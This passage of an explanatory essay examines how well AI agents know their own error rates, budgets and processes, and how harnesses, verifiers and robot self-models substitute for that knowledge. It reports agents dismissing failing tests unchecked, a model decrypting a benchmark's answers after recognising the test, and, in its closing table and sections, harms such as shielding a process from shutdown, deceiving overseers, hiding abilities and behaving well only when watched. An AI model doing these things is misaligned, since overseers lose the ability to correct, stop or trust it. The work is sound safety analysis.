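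Seeing the finished code didn't help the models tell successes from failures either. All three did slightly better before the agent had written any new code, although with only 100 tasks the differences could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one case, a reviewer that had not seen the proposed change gave a 45 per cent chance of success, because the agent would have to know the exact name of a browser setting. The reviewer that saw the change gave 82 per cent, but the change failed.

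Looking for bugs cost 52 cents, compared with 23 cents for an ordinary review. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered all the estimates by about the same amount. A standard statistical correction of the ordinary reviews did this far better, leaving an average calibration error of 0.01 instead of 0.30. For the other two models, looking for bugs lowered estimates more on code that failed, which suggests that it found some real problems, but the samples were again too small to be sure.

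Overconfidence about the average is easier to repair than poor discrimination, because software outside the agent can correct it by scaling every estimate up or down. Scaling doesn't fix poor discrimination because it leaves the order of the tasks unchanged.

#### Small and large models

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, with the much larger GLM-5.2 on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal. The models overestimated their success by 38, 22 and 13 percentage points respectively on the easier of two benchmarks, and by 41, 24 and 15 points on the harder one.

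The larger model seems to predict its own success more accurately, but much of the difference comes from how often the models succeed. On the easier benchmark, the three models predicted success rates of about 80, 77 and 86 per cent, but their actual rates were 42, 55 and 73 per cent. The predictions were similar, and GLM-5.2's was closest to its actual rate. In one extreme case, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88 per cent chance of success on the same task, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

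The results are similar on the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and an agent that always predicts 50 per cent scores 0.25. The small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40, so they would have done better by always predicting 50 per cent. GLM-5.2 scored 0.21, but it could have scored about 0.20 by always predicting its average success rate.

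Extra attempts helped the small models find correct solutions. Given 32 attempts, Tmax-9B solved 84 per cent of the easier tasks at least once, more than GLM-5.2 solved in a single attempt. But an agent can benefit from this only if it can recognise the attempt that worked. Suvarna and colleagues showed each model the same 32 attempts at each task, all by Qwen3.5-9B, and asked it to choose one. A random choice would have been correct 42 per cent of the time. Always choosing a correct attempt when there was one would have raised this to 85 per cent. Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly 54 per cent of the time, Tmax-9B 55 per cent and GLM-5.2 65 per cent. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of its 32 attempts as successful when only one was.

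### Errors that cause more errors

The checking example assumed that every step fails at the same rate. If this is true and the agent never corrects itself, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ, where p is the chance of getting one step right. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to calculate how long a task an agent can complete with probability s:

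H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that is 99 per cent accurate per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, while 99.9 per cent accuracy raises that to about 693. An agent watching single steps would see little difference between the two rates and could badly misjudge which long jobs it can finish.

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether the rate is constant. They gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number. Each turn, they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Most models got the first turn right almost every time, but even Qwen3-32B, the best model tested, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

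Long conversations might be harder for a model whatever they contain, so Sinha and colleagues also rewrote the models' earlier answers to include a chosen share of mistakes. They scored each new addition separately, so an earlier mistake in the running total did not count again. The more mistakes the history contained, the more new ones the models made. Larger models did better on long histories without mistakes, but they were no less prone to this effect, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest it arises because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong answers is likely to continue with another.

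Telling the models to verify their answers didn't fully solve the problem. Deleting the earlier turns reduced it, and Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. The remedy was therefore to have the model pay less attention to its earlier answers, which doesn't require a better self-model.

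An agent can't ignore its record when the record holds something it needs. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-8B, process a ledger and number each entry. Without interference, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval raised one number in the model's history by ten, the model went on counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When the software put the correct count before each new message, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs. This model did not reason before answering, and the software had to know the correct count already.

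In software projects, old mistakes also remain in the code. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had ten current coding agents build features in stages, each extending the agent's own earlier code. The benchmark has 73 features, each with two to ten stages. The agents could write and run their own tests but did not see the results of the researchers' tests.

Across all agents, 62.7 per cent of first stages passed, but only 28.5 per cent of finished features worked. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the ten, passed 83.6 per cent of first stages and completed 49.3 per cent of features. New functions in a stage worked 70.2 per cent of the time if the previous stage had passed, and 22.6 per cent if it had failed. A large gap remained when Wang and colleagues compared agents at the same stage of the same feature, so harder stages don't explain it. In almost three quarters of the later failures,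 they found a defect left over from an earlier stage.

On this kind of work, compacting an agent's context, which summarises its memory, hurt performance much less than mistakes the agent hadn't noticed. Among stages with fewer than 100 tool calls, those with compacted context did only 5 or 6 percentage points worse than others of similar length.

### Noticing mistakes

The value of a check changes when it can miss errors, which it never did in the earlier example. In the stages after a failure, the FeatureArc agents missed the earlier error 94.9 per cent of the time. They noticed it in only 50 cases and repaired it in 34 of those, so they were much worse at finding errors than at fixing them.

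The agents' own tests did little to predict whether their code worked. When an agent's last test passed, the new functions worked 52.7 per cent of the time, and when it failed they worked 45.2 per cent of the time. A difference this small hardly justifies one step of testing, let alone five. Agents also tended to dismiss failing tests. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent decided the failure was unrelated to its work or had been there before. It confirmed this by running the same test on the original code in only 23 of those stages.

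The tests are weak partly because an agent that has misread a requirement can write the same misreading into its test. Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages in which the agent tested every requirement and passed its own tests but failed the researchers' tests. In 34 of them, the agent's first error was on something its instructions stated explicitly.

An agent that waits for a sign of trouble before checking its work may check too late. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents and found that visible signs of failure often came much later than the error that decided the outcome. The run could often still have been saved for a while after that error, so regular checks might catch it in time. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found that missed checks were less common than gaps in the evidence but were more strongly associated with failure. However,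 36.9 per cent of the successful runs also contained errors, so an agent that gave up whenever it found one would abandon many runs that would have succeeded.

#### When the mistake is visible

Agents do better when their surroundings show them that something has gone wrong. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,403 errors by agents using websites and desktop programs. In one run, an agent searching for flights typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed a step later and soon returned to the airline's page.

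The agents recovered unaided from 54.8 per cent of errors in the desktop tasks, typically within two steps, and from 32.8 per cent in a separate set of web tasks. These rates are far higher than in FeatureArc, probably because a wrong page appears on the screen at once, while a misread requirement may have no visible effect until somebody tests for it.

Recovering from errors seems to help agents finish a task only if they recover from every one. They finished 60.0 per cent of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, compared with 20.6 per cent when they recovered from none and 18.0 per cent when they recovered from some. After recovering from one error, they recovered from 76.0 per cent of later errors of the same type but only 47.5 per cent of errors of a different type. They may have learned from the first error, but some types may also be easier to recover from.

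#### Correcting an answer without new evidence

Researchers have also tested whether a model can improve an answer just by reconsidering it. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) describes the earlier evidence as mixed and argues that the result depends on the task. In some earlier experiments, reconsidering made the answers worse.

Reconsidering its answers may not help a model, because it may change correct answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. On reconsidering, it fixes half of its 20 mistakes but spoils one in eight of its correct answers, so its score stays at 80. To benefit, the model needs discrimination, the ability to tell its correct answers from its wrong ones.

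Models also seem to correct mistakes less readily when the mistakes are their own. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that Tsui called this a "blind spot" and traced it to a shortage of corrections in training examples. Adding the word "Wait" restored some of their ability to correct themselves. In a small test by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own code 23 percentage points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's code 19 points higher than its own, so not every model favours its own work.

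Developers can train models to correct themselves. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) lists several such methods, including reinforcement learning over multiple rounds of revision. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) notes that training may work by teaching a model to keep answers it is confident about and change the others. If so, the gains come from better use of self-knowledge the model already has.

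### Whether better calibration improves the work

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small agent based on Qwen2.5-7B to predict at every step whether it would complete its task. The training penalised the squared difference between the prediction and the result, so the average penalty is lowest when the prediction equals the true chance of success. If that chance is 30 per cent, predicting 0.3 gives an average penalty of 0.21, and predicting 0.7 gives 0.37.

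In ALFWorld, a text-based simulated household, the agent's average calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of the improvement came from learning that failure was common, but the agent also got better at telling successful runs from failed ones. Among the 10 per cent of early steps where it was most confident, the share that belonged to successful runs rose from 49 per cent to between 56 and 66 per cent, depending on the version of the training. The agent also began to recognise at its first step which tasks it would fail.

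However, the agent didn't complete more tasks. Its success rate was 20.1 per cent before training and between 18.9 and 20.3 per cent afterwards. Its average confidence over the first three steps also didn't become more useful for choosing the more promising half of the tasks, because the untrained agent could already do that. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, success rose from 14.6 to 26.2 per cent. But the training there also rewarded the agent for winning, so the increase isn't evidence that better calibration helped.

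The evidence so far therefore shows that better self-assessment helps an agent choose what to attempt and when to stop, but not that it makes the agent better at the work itself. Better choices can still be valuable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made money on its contracts without becoming a better programmer, and in the checking example an accurate error rate cuts the cost of the same job by more than a quarter. That saving would probably be much smaller with checks as weak as the FeatureArc agents' own tests. None of these experiments gave an agent its true error rate and measured whether it then checked its work at better intervals.

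Newer models aren't reliably better calibrated. The Claude family improved in Barkan and colleagues' first experiment, but the other families did not, and the later models that Kaddour and colleagues tested were still far too optimistic. Overconfidence can also shrink without any gain in self-knowledge. A model that always predicts 90 per cent is 68 points too high when it succeeds 22 per cent of the time, but only 10 points too high when it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. If developers then give it harder tasks, its success rate falls and its overconfidence grows again.

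*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra mostly overestimated how long tasks would take, whereas the models in the BAGEN experiments had underestimated how many tokens they would need. The *AgentTime* agents also relied heavily on clues in the transcript to estimate how long a finished run had taken. When the researchers removed those clues, the typical error grew about fivefold for Sol and nearly doubled for Fable.

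Newer models recover more often from visible mistakes. On the desktop tasks that Duan and colleagues studied, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9 per cent of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 45.6 per cent. But more capable models are not yet clearly better at finding hidden mistakes. In FeatureArc, Claude Opus 5.5 completed almost three times as many features as DeepSeek V4 Pro, the weakest of the ten agents. Yet after a failed stage, Opus overlooked the earlier error 95.2 per cent of the time, compared with 96.6 per cent for DeepSeek.

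## Getting the benefits without a self-model inside the agent

Ordinary software can do much of what an agent would otherwise need self-knowledge to do. The Budget Tracker already counts an agent's tool calls, and a harness can also stop the agent when it reaches its limit. Developers can also train an agent to avoid harmful actions without teaching it why they are harmful, or give it a job so narrow that somebody else looks after its hardware. If these substitutes provide most of the benefits of a self-model, self-ignorance is much less of a handicap than the failures of unprotected agents suggest.

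### Protection from the harness

The Copilot agent that stopped itself had not checked which process on its list was its own. A guard in the harness can make that check. Operating systems record each process's parent, the process that started it. Before a command runs, the guard looks up the parent of the process that will run it, then the parent's parent, and so on to the top of the tree. The program that runs the agent is on this path, so the guard refuses any command that would stop a process on it. The model needs no information about its own process, because that part of the self-model is in the guard.

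The check is harder when a command chooses its targets as it runs, as Copilot's did, because the process numbers don't appear in the text the guard examines. Running the agent's commands under a separate user account is more dependable, since an operating system doesn't normally let one ordinary account stop another's processes. But a command that fills the disk or memory can still bring the harness down.

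OpenClaw's *PTY and Process Supervision Plan* puts one program, a supervisor, in charge of everything the agent starts. The supervisor launches each command, applies time limits and stops a command together with any further processes it has started. One stated aim is "no unsafe process matching heuristics", which rules out guessing from process names like "node". A time limit could also have ended the endless loops that Ash left running. But the supervisor keeps its records only in memory and deliberately does not recover active runs after a restart, so a program that survives the restart may be left unsupervised.

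Stopping a process can also fail without the agent or the harness detecting it. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) lists process control among the open problems for agent software, because a task's ID may refer to a wrapper, a program that only launched the real one. The harness can then report that the task has stopped while the real program keeps running. The proposed remedy is an ID that covers a process and all its descendants, and a check afterwards that they have all stopped.

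An agent can wait for something without writing an endless loop. In *L3M* (2026), a harness for long-running agents, the agent can name a condition, such as the end of a software build, and the harness watches for it and wakes the agent when it occurs. A model can have at most sixteen of these watches, each with its own limit on wake-ups.

Harnesses can also protect an agent's records and permissions. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent asks for approval less often. Anthropic's release notes for version 2.1.205 list a new rule for this mode that blocks tampering with the files that record a session. In auto mode, the harness also now asks before deleting a folder if it can't tell from context which folder the command refers to. Permissions don't depend on the agent's memory. If Summer Yue's agent had lacked permission to delete emails, it would not have mattered that compaction removed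 her instruction.

The same release notes show that harnesses have bugs too. Before this version, deleting a temporary copy of a project on Windows could also remove files outside it, and a user's message could be lost if it arrived just before the run reached its turn limit.

#### How much a simple rule can recover

The guards and supervisors come with no measurements of how much damage they prevent, but there are good measurements of how much it helps to manage the context window for the agent. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, ran four open models with and without this help. Without it, a run ended with an error when the conversation outgrew the window. The simplest kind of help replaced old tool outputs with short placeholders. A fuller version also stored the originals and summarised the oldest messages when space was still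 short. The table shows the share of SWE-bench bugs fixed by Nemotron-3 550B, the largest of the four models.

| Window (tokens) | No help | Placeholders only | Fuller version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 6.4% | 51.4% | 55.6% |
| 64,000 | 29.4% | 63.8% | 63.4% |
| 96,000 | 51.0% | 65.0% | 66.8% |
| 128,000 | 59.8% | 65.2% | 65.8% |

In the smallest window, 32,000 tokens, a mechanical rule made the model eight times as successful without requiring it to notice that the window was filling up. The model then did nearly as well as it had without help at 128,000 tokens. Averaged over the four models and all the kinds of help, the gain on these bugs was 35.7 percentage points at 32,000 tokens but only 2.7 at 128,000. Most of the gain came from preventing overflow, which ended 78.7 per cent of unaided runs at 32,000 tokens and 8.7 per cent at 128,000.

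The harness also had a crude substitute for an agent's ability to recognise that it is stuck. It sent the model a reminder after five identical tool calls in a row, ended the run after eight identical failing calls, and capped every run at 300 steps. An agent that varied its failing command slightly each time would not trigger the first two rules. Fan and colleagues left these protections on throughout, so their results don't show how much the protections helped.

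#### Checking by something other than the agent

An outside verifier can test an agent's work without any information about the agent. Fan and colleagues' harness did this in a small way by checking each Python file for errors, such as undefined names, as soon as the model edited it. Tests written by someone else can catch more errors, because they don't repeat the agent's misreading of the task.

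Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of an agent's 100 finished tasks are faulty. A verifier that catches 90 per cent of the faulty tasks and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the good ones passes 57 good tasks and 4 faulty ones, so about 93 per cent of the accepted work is good. An agent that catches only 5 per cent of its own faults, as in FeatureArc, passes 60 good tasks and 38 faulty ones, so only about 61 per cent of its accepted work is good.

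However, someone has to supply the verifier, and a customer who asks for a new feature rarely supplies a full set of tests for it. A verifier also gives its result only after the agent has done the work, whereas an accurate forecast of failure would have made the attempt unnecessary.

### Avoidance learned in training

An agent can learn to avoid an action without learning what makes it harmful. Suppose developers train a coding agent on thousands of simulated machines and give it no reward whenever it stops its own process. That ends the run, but the training program keeps going outside it and can make the action less likely in later runs. The artificial pain proposed for AIXI would have to work within one agent's lifetime, whereas training penalties can be based on the destruction of many earlier copies.

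Avoidance of this kind already gives deployed language models some protection, which is why compaction did little to weaken general safety norms in Chen's experiments. Developers can train a model on those norms because the norms apply everywhere, but they can't train it in advance on a rule that a single user types during a session.

How well the avoidance works in a new situation depends on what the training examples had in common. If every penalised command stopped a process named "node", the agent might still shut down the whole machine. It might also leave old test servers running when the user wants them stopped. An agent that can identify its own process has a way to tell these cases apart.

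The closest experiment is on robots. Iqbal and Kumar (2026), in *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?*, simulated four-legged and humanoid robots with weakened motors, extra loads or slippery feet. Each robot made two fairly safe test walks and then chose one of three routes or declined the mission. All the planners learned from the same experience, but they learned different things:

- a plain policy learned which choice a fully informed planner would make;
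- a penalised policy learned the same, but with a fixed amount subtracted from the score of any route the robot could not manage;
- two outcome models learned to predict what would happen on a route, one by judging each route as a whole and the other by estimating the robot's chance of success on each kind of terrain.

The terrain model estimates the chance of success on each section of a route and multiplies the estimates. In Iqbal and Kumar's illustration, the chance is 0.71 on stairs, 0.85 over boxes, 0.68 on rough ground and 0.995 on each gentle slope. The direct route crosses the first three, which gives 0.71 × 0.85 × 0.68, or about 0.41. A mixed route with the boxes and three slopes has a chance of 0.84, and a detour over six slopes has 0.97. If the operator raises the required chance to 0.9, the planner switches from the mixed route to the detour. The plain policy has only a preference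 for the mixed route. Under a stricter requirement, it can demand more confidence in that preference, and it declines the mission if it doesn't have enough.

Iqbal and Kumar then allowed each planner to choose an unmanageable route on at most 5 per cent of missions. With the four-legged robot, the plain policy declined about 32 per cent of missions and the outcome models declined 7 to 8 per cent. With the humanoid, the plain policy declined 57 per cent and the outcome models declined 35 to 36 per cent.

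A well-chosen penalty nearly closed the gap for the four-legged robot and narrowed it for the humanoid. But the best penalty changed with the risk limit, and at the strictest limit the terrain model kept more missions than any penalty tested. Any such penalty, including those Lamb and colleagues used for overspending, fixes one trade-off between caution and usefulness during training, but the operator may later need a different one.

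This comparison also somewhat favoured the outcome models. Iqbal and Kumar acknowledge that a policy given the risk limit as an input might have learned to switch routes. Every planner also saw the results of the test walks, so even the penalised policy had information about its own body. The experiment therefore compares two uses of that information and does not test a robot that lacks it entirely.

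### Leaving the hardware to someone else

A chess program can beat any human player without representing the computer it runs on. It needs the time left on its clock, but the interface supplies that figure, and its programmers can write a short rule for how long to spend on each move, such as a fortieth of the remaining time. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, estimates how reliable each part of a prediction is, and its users need little other self-assessment from it.

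Game-playing systems do so well partly because engineers choose the hardware, restart crashed programs and replace failed disks, and partly because a game has a definite end. Their success is good evidence that high ability in a field doesn't require a self-model, but it's weak evidence about agents whose job includes looking after computers. An agent asked to run a weekend tournament between chess programs on a rented server, for example, has to find disk space, keep to a budget and restart whatever crashes.

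Developers could split that job among several narrow programs, none of which models its own substrate. Whoever assigns the work would still have to predict what each program can do and what resources it will need. A person or a fixed schedule is enough when the tasks are similar, as in a factory. When the tasks vary, the program that coordinates the work needs many of the facts that the narrow programs lack.

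### Robots with and without a model of their bodies

Robotics allows a more direct test, because an engineer can break a robot's leg and see whether a model of its body helps it to walk again. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson did this in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (2006). Their four-legged robot had eight motors and started without a model of how its parts fitted together. It made a random movement, recorded the readings from its tilt sensors, and generated 15 candidate models that could explain them. It then searched for the movement for which the models' predictions differed most, since that movement would rule out the most candidates. After 16 rounds, it used the best model to work out how to walk.

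When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot repeated the process, found that the leg had become shorter and worked out a new gait. Robots that made 16 random movements inferred their bodies less accurately with the same amount of computation. According to Bongard and colleagues, recovering by physical trial and error without a model would have taken hundreds or thousands of tests. Bongard told Scientific American that so many tests would be too risky for a planetary rover, which might damage itself further or "fall off a cliff".

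*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014; published in *Nature* in 2015) showed that a robot could recover quickly from damage without working out what was wrong with it. The six-legged robot had a table of about 13,000 gaits and their predicted speeds. When it slowed down, it tried a promising gait, measured the result and adjusted its predictions for that gait and similar ones. If a leg was missing, several gaits that relied on that leg would do badly, and the robot would move on to others without ever representing the missing leg. It typically needed 8 trials and 66 seconds. Damage had slowed a standard gait to about 0.04 metres per second, while the gaits the robot found reached between 0.17 and 0.24 metres per second.

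But the robot did start with a model of its body. Cully and colleagues had computed the table by simulating millions of movements of the intact robot. The press release, *Robots that can recover from damage in minutes* (2015), describes this as the robot using "a computer simulation of itself". Searches for a gait without the table did not find one that worked. So the experiment shows that a robot can recover without diagnosing the damage if it has good predictions about its undamaged body, which its engineers can prepare in advance. The eight trials can't be compared directly with Bongard's 16 movements, since the robots and tasks were different.

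#### Newer experiments

*Nine Trials to Recover* (2026) points out that preparing such a table takes a lot of computing for each robot design. Predictions from short tests can also mislead. In *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, Kim (2026) simulated a six-legged robot that had to keep going from wherever its last attempt had left it. Kim's method used long test runs of robots with various kinds of damage, and its predictions accounted for which leg had failed and how. Robots using it ended with a very poor gait 27.8 percentage points less often than those using a method modelled on Cully's, and 17.6 points less often than those that kept their old gait. The method modelled on Cully's therefore led to a very poor gait about 10 points more often than making no change.

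The apparent advantage may not come from knowing what is broken, because the two methods differed in several other ways. In Kim's own tests, the clearest contributor was caution about uncertain predictions. The comparison also used a simplified version of Cully's method.

Self-models have meanwhile become much easier to learn. *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (Hu, Lin and Lipson, 2023) describes a robot arm that learned its own shape and movement from a single ordinary camera. The finished model took up 333 kilobytes, less than many photographs. After the researchers bent part of the arm, a mismatch between the model's predictions and the camera images revealed the damage, and retraining on new images corrected the predictions. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) describes a humanoid that can tell which of several bodies is its own, the kind of fact Byrnes's supercomputer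 in Mexico lacked, because only its own body moves when it sends a command.

For some jobs a body model is hard to replace. Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026), in *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, built a flexible robot wrist that estimates the forces on it from how far it has bent. An arm used these estimates to slide the wrist along a curved surface. The intact wrist stayed in contact for 85 per cent of the path. After the researchers burned one of its six actuators and cut another, it soon lost contact and failed. It then adjusted its model using a minute of data and a few seconds of computation, and again stayed in contact for 85 per cent of the path over three trials. A new way of moving would not have been enough, because the damage had changed how the wrist's bending related to the forces on it. However, the wrist needed readings from a separate force sensor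 to adjust its model.

*RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for replacing an agent's self-model with one outside it. It leaves a trained robot controller unchanged and models the body in separate software between the controller and the robot. After each short series of movements, this software calculates which commands would have produced the same motion in the original robot. If the arm moved only half as far as it should have, the software infers that the arm has weakened and enlarges the next commands. It compares this explanation with others, including that nothing has changed, by how well each predicts the next movement.

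Zhang and colleagues tested eleven hidden changes in simulation, such as weak joints, delays and heavy loads. The average success rate across five controllers rose from 27.8 to 62.9 per cent. The table gives results for one controller, Cosmos Policy.

| Method | Success with hidden changes | Success with nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.0% | 95.0% |
| Recognise changes like those in training | 44.8% | 90.0% |
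| Keep retraining a model of the robot (the best rival) | 52.3% | 81.3% |
| RoboAda | 69.6% | 95.0% |

The software that fitted an explicit model to the current body did much better than the version using learned recognition. When changes only scaled, shifted or delayed the commands, it succeeded 77.9 per cent of the time, against 82.9 per cent for a version that Zhang and colleagues gave an exact description of the change. So the system got most of the benefit of self-knowledge here without giving any such knowledge to the part that plans.

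### When the plan has to change

RoboAda works because the original plan is usually still good. The arm should still carry the box to the basket, but it needs stronger commands. In Iqbal and Kumar's missions, the damaged robot needs a different route. Correcting commands between the planner and the motors can't produce one, so the planner has to receive information about what the body can now do.

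Software agents face the same division. A harness can carry out a command safely, but it has little information about why the agent chose it or what comes next. Suppose, for example, that a job has 200 one-minute commands, four of which each have a 10 per cent chance of destroying the agent's files, and that a backup also takes a minute. Backing up before every command adds 200 minutes. The best fixed schedule, a backup about every 32 commands, adds about 6 minutes of backups and another 6 or 7 of work that the agent can expect to repeat. An agent that recognises the four risky commands and backs up only before those adds 4 minutes.

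A list of risky commands in the harness would work equally well if it included all four. But a command's risk can depend on what the agent did earlier. Deleting a folder is harmless if the agent has copied its notes elsewhere, but it destroys them if the agent moved its only copy there an hour ago. The harness could protect every folder the agent has written to, but this would block a lot of ordinary work.

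The same limit affects memory. In one version of Fan and colleagues' harness, the model could retrieve any old tool output that a placeholder had replaced. In 36 of the 64 settings with this option, the models never used it, and the option did not improve accuracy. They may not have needed the old outputs, since an agent can often just rerun a command. But when an agent does need one, the harness can only keep it available. The agent still has to request it, which depends on its sense of what its next step requires and what it no longer has.

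Engineers also can't write a rule for a danger they haven't thought of. Cully and colleagues criticized this limit in robots that could diagnose only the failures their designers had anticipated. The fixes listed in Claude Code's release notes suggest that software harnesses also improve one discovered problem at a time. RoboAda copes with changes it never saw in training, but its designers chose the general forms that a change can take. Adjusting the commands would not free a joint that had jammed completely.

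Software outside the agent can respond to an unfamiliar situation by stopping. Iqbal and Kumar's planners did not attempt the mission when a robot's test walks differed too much from those in the data, although this check is not guaranteed to catch every unusual robot. A harness can likewise pause and ask a person. That is often the right choice, but an agent that pauses at every surprise loses much of the benefit of working alone, and the harness still has to detect that something is unusual.

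The distinction between the agent and its outside help may also be weakening. Coding agents now write parts of their own harnesses, according to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), so the quality of the protections in those parts depends partly on how well the agent understands the system it runs on. *L3M* limits the danger by checking each tool an agent writes and giving the tool only the powers the agent already had. Those checks can stop an agent from widening its own permissions, but they can't add a backup the agent didn't think to include.

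## Which kinds of self-knowledge are useful and which are dangerous

If customers pay for agents that know more about themselves, the safety benefit of ignorance disappears only where the self-knowledge they want is also dangerous. A developer might be able to sell an agent that tracks its budget perfectly but does not know who can switch it off. Whether this is possible depends on how well the different kinds of self-knowledge can be separated.

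For each kind of self-knowledge, the table lists the work that needs it and the harm it could enable. To cause any of these harms, an agent needs a reason as well as the knowledge. That reason could come from a flaw in its training or from a malicious user.

| What the agent knows | Work that needs it | Harm it could enable |
|---|---|---|
| How much of its budget is left | Long searches, bug fixes, any job with a fixed price | Splitting an unauthorised job into small charges that set off no spending alarm |
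| Where its memory is | Saving instructions before compaction, making backups, clearing a disk | Hiding a copy of notes that its owner has ordered it to delete |
| How often it errs | Choosing tasks, timing checks, asking for help | Attempting only the attacks it would probably get away with |
| Which process and machine run it | Administering servers, restarting crashed programs | Shielding its process from people who want to stop it |
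| Who can stop or retrain it | Getting approval from the right person, spotting an impostor | Deceiving or locking out those people, or hiding an ability so that they don't train it away |
| Whether it is in a test | Little paid work, apart from telling a practice system from a live one | Behaving well only when somebody is checking |

Knowing its budget does little to make an agent dangerous, because an agent trying to stay under a spending alarm must also know that the alarm exists and what triggers it. Knowing which process runs it is more dangerous, because the agent needs hardly anything else to protect that process. A budget figure and an accurate error rate are useful in almost every paid job, whereas only some jobs involve the agent's own process and machine.

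### Why the kinds might come apart

An agent can be told that 165,000 tokens remain without learning who owns the server or who can shut it down. A model that is good at one kind of self-knowledge is also not necessarily good at another. In the BAGEN experiments, models that were better at their tasks were only slightly better at forecasting the cost, and Barkan and colleagues found that newer and larger models were mostly no better at predicting which tasks they would solve. Yet *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the ability to recognise a test as apparently increasing with model size. That trend has exceptions, at least in what models mention. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 commented on being in a test significantly more than earlier models, although the company's Opus and Mythos models were more capable.

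A developer could also try to keep the dangerous facts out of training. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes filtering details of particular training environments, tests and methods of oversight out of a model's pretraining data, the text it learns from first. A model could presumably still fix bugs or book flights without having read how its developer tests it. Cam considers the filtering technically feasible, but admits that the case for it rests heavily on intuition and conceptual argument. Cam's research group, Geodesic, is still running experiments. Filtering would probably also make a model less useful for AI safety research, so a developer might need a second, unfiltered model for that work.

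### Why they might come together

The Copilot agent would not have stopped itself if it had checked its own process ID. An agent that knows this ID could also notice that an administrator was about to stop it, or set up a program to restart it afterwards, so the same fact is both useful and dangerous. Even with a guard in the harness, an agent with permission to list processes can still look up the ID.

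An agent searching for one useful setting can find others. *MISR* (2024), a set of tests of whether agents can use facts about their own code and configuration, includes a task with a direct and an indirect solution. In the indirect solution, the agent explores the machine and discovers that editing a configuration file would make the agent itself respond faster. In a real system, the same file might also hold the agent's time limit or permissions.

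A capable model may infer what its developer withholds. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) recounts how a user named Degrave asked GPT-3.5 for the source code at the model's own web address. GPT-3.5 invented code that called a language model much like itself, which suggests that its training data contained enough about OpenAI for a plausible guess. By 2026 models could do much more than guess. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026), from Anthropic, describes cases in which the model worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, and decrypted the answers. BrowseComp is supposed to measure the ability to follow scattered clues to a conclusion, and a developer could hardly remove that ability and still sell a good research agent.

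*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) makes this into a general argument. It concerns situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is, where it is running and whether people are training, testing or using it. The paper divides this into five levels:

1. recognising that it is an AI;
2. telling one context from another, such as a test from ordinary use;
3. understanding how its training works;
4. reasoning about what its outputs will mean for its own future;
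5. predicting its own behaviour and the limits of its reasoning.

The paper argues that better logical reasoning moves a model up these levels, and that the serious danger lies at the fourth and fifth. The claim about reasoning is plausible for the first four levels, since a good reasoner can build on each to reach the next. It fits the fifth less well, because an agent can estimate its error rate by counting its failures, without knowing how its training works or what will happen to it.

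Some evidence from training also suggests that developers will find it hard to keep models ignorant. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, describes an attempt to train models not to work covertly against their developers. The researchers first discarded every example in which a model showed awareness of being tested, but awareness still rose during the short training run. Hobbhahn expects anyone who trains a modern model by reinforcement learning to see the same rise by default. Discarding examples does not remove what the model already knew about tests, so Cam's filter, which acts earlier, might work better. But training tasks resemble tests, and a model could learn to recognise tests from the tasks alone.

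How much the useful and dangerous kinds of self-knowledge overlap depends on the job. An agent that answers questions about lost parcels can work well with a budget and a realistic idea of its error rate. An agent that administers a company's servers has to know which accounts can stop which programs, and those programs may include its own.

### How well models recognise tests

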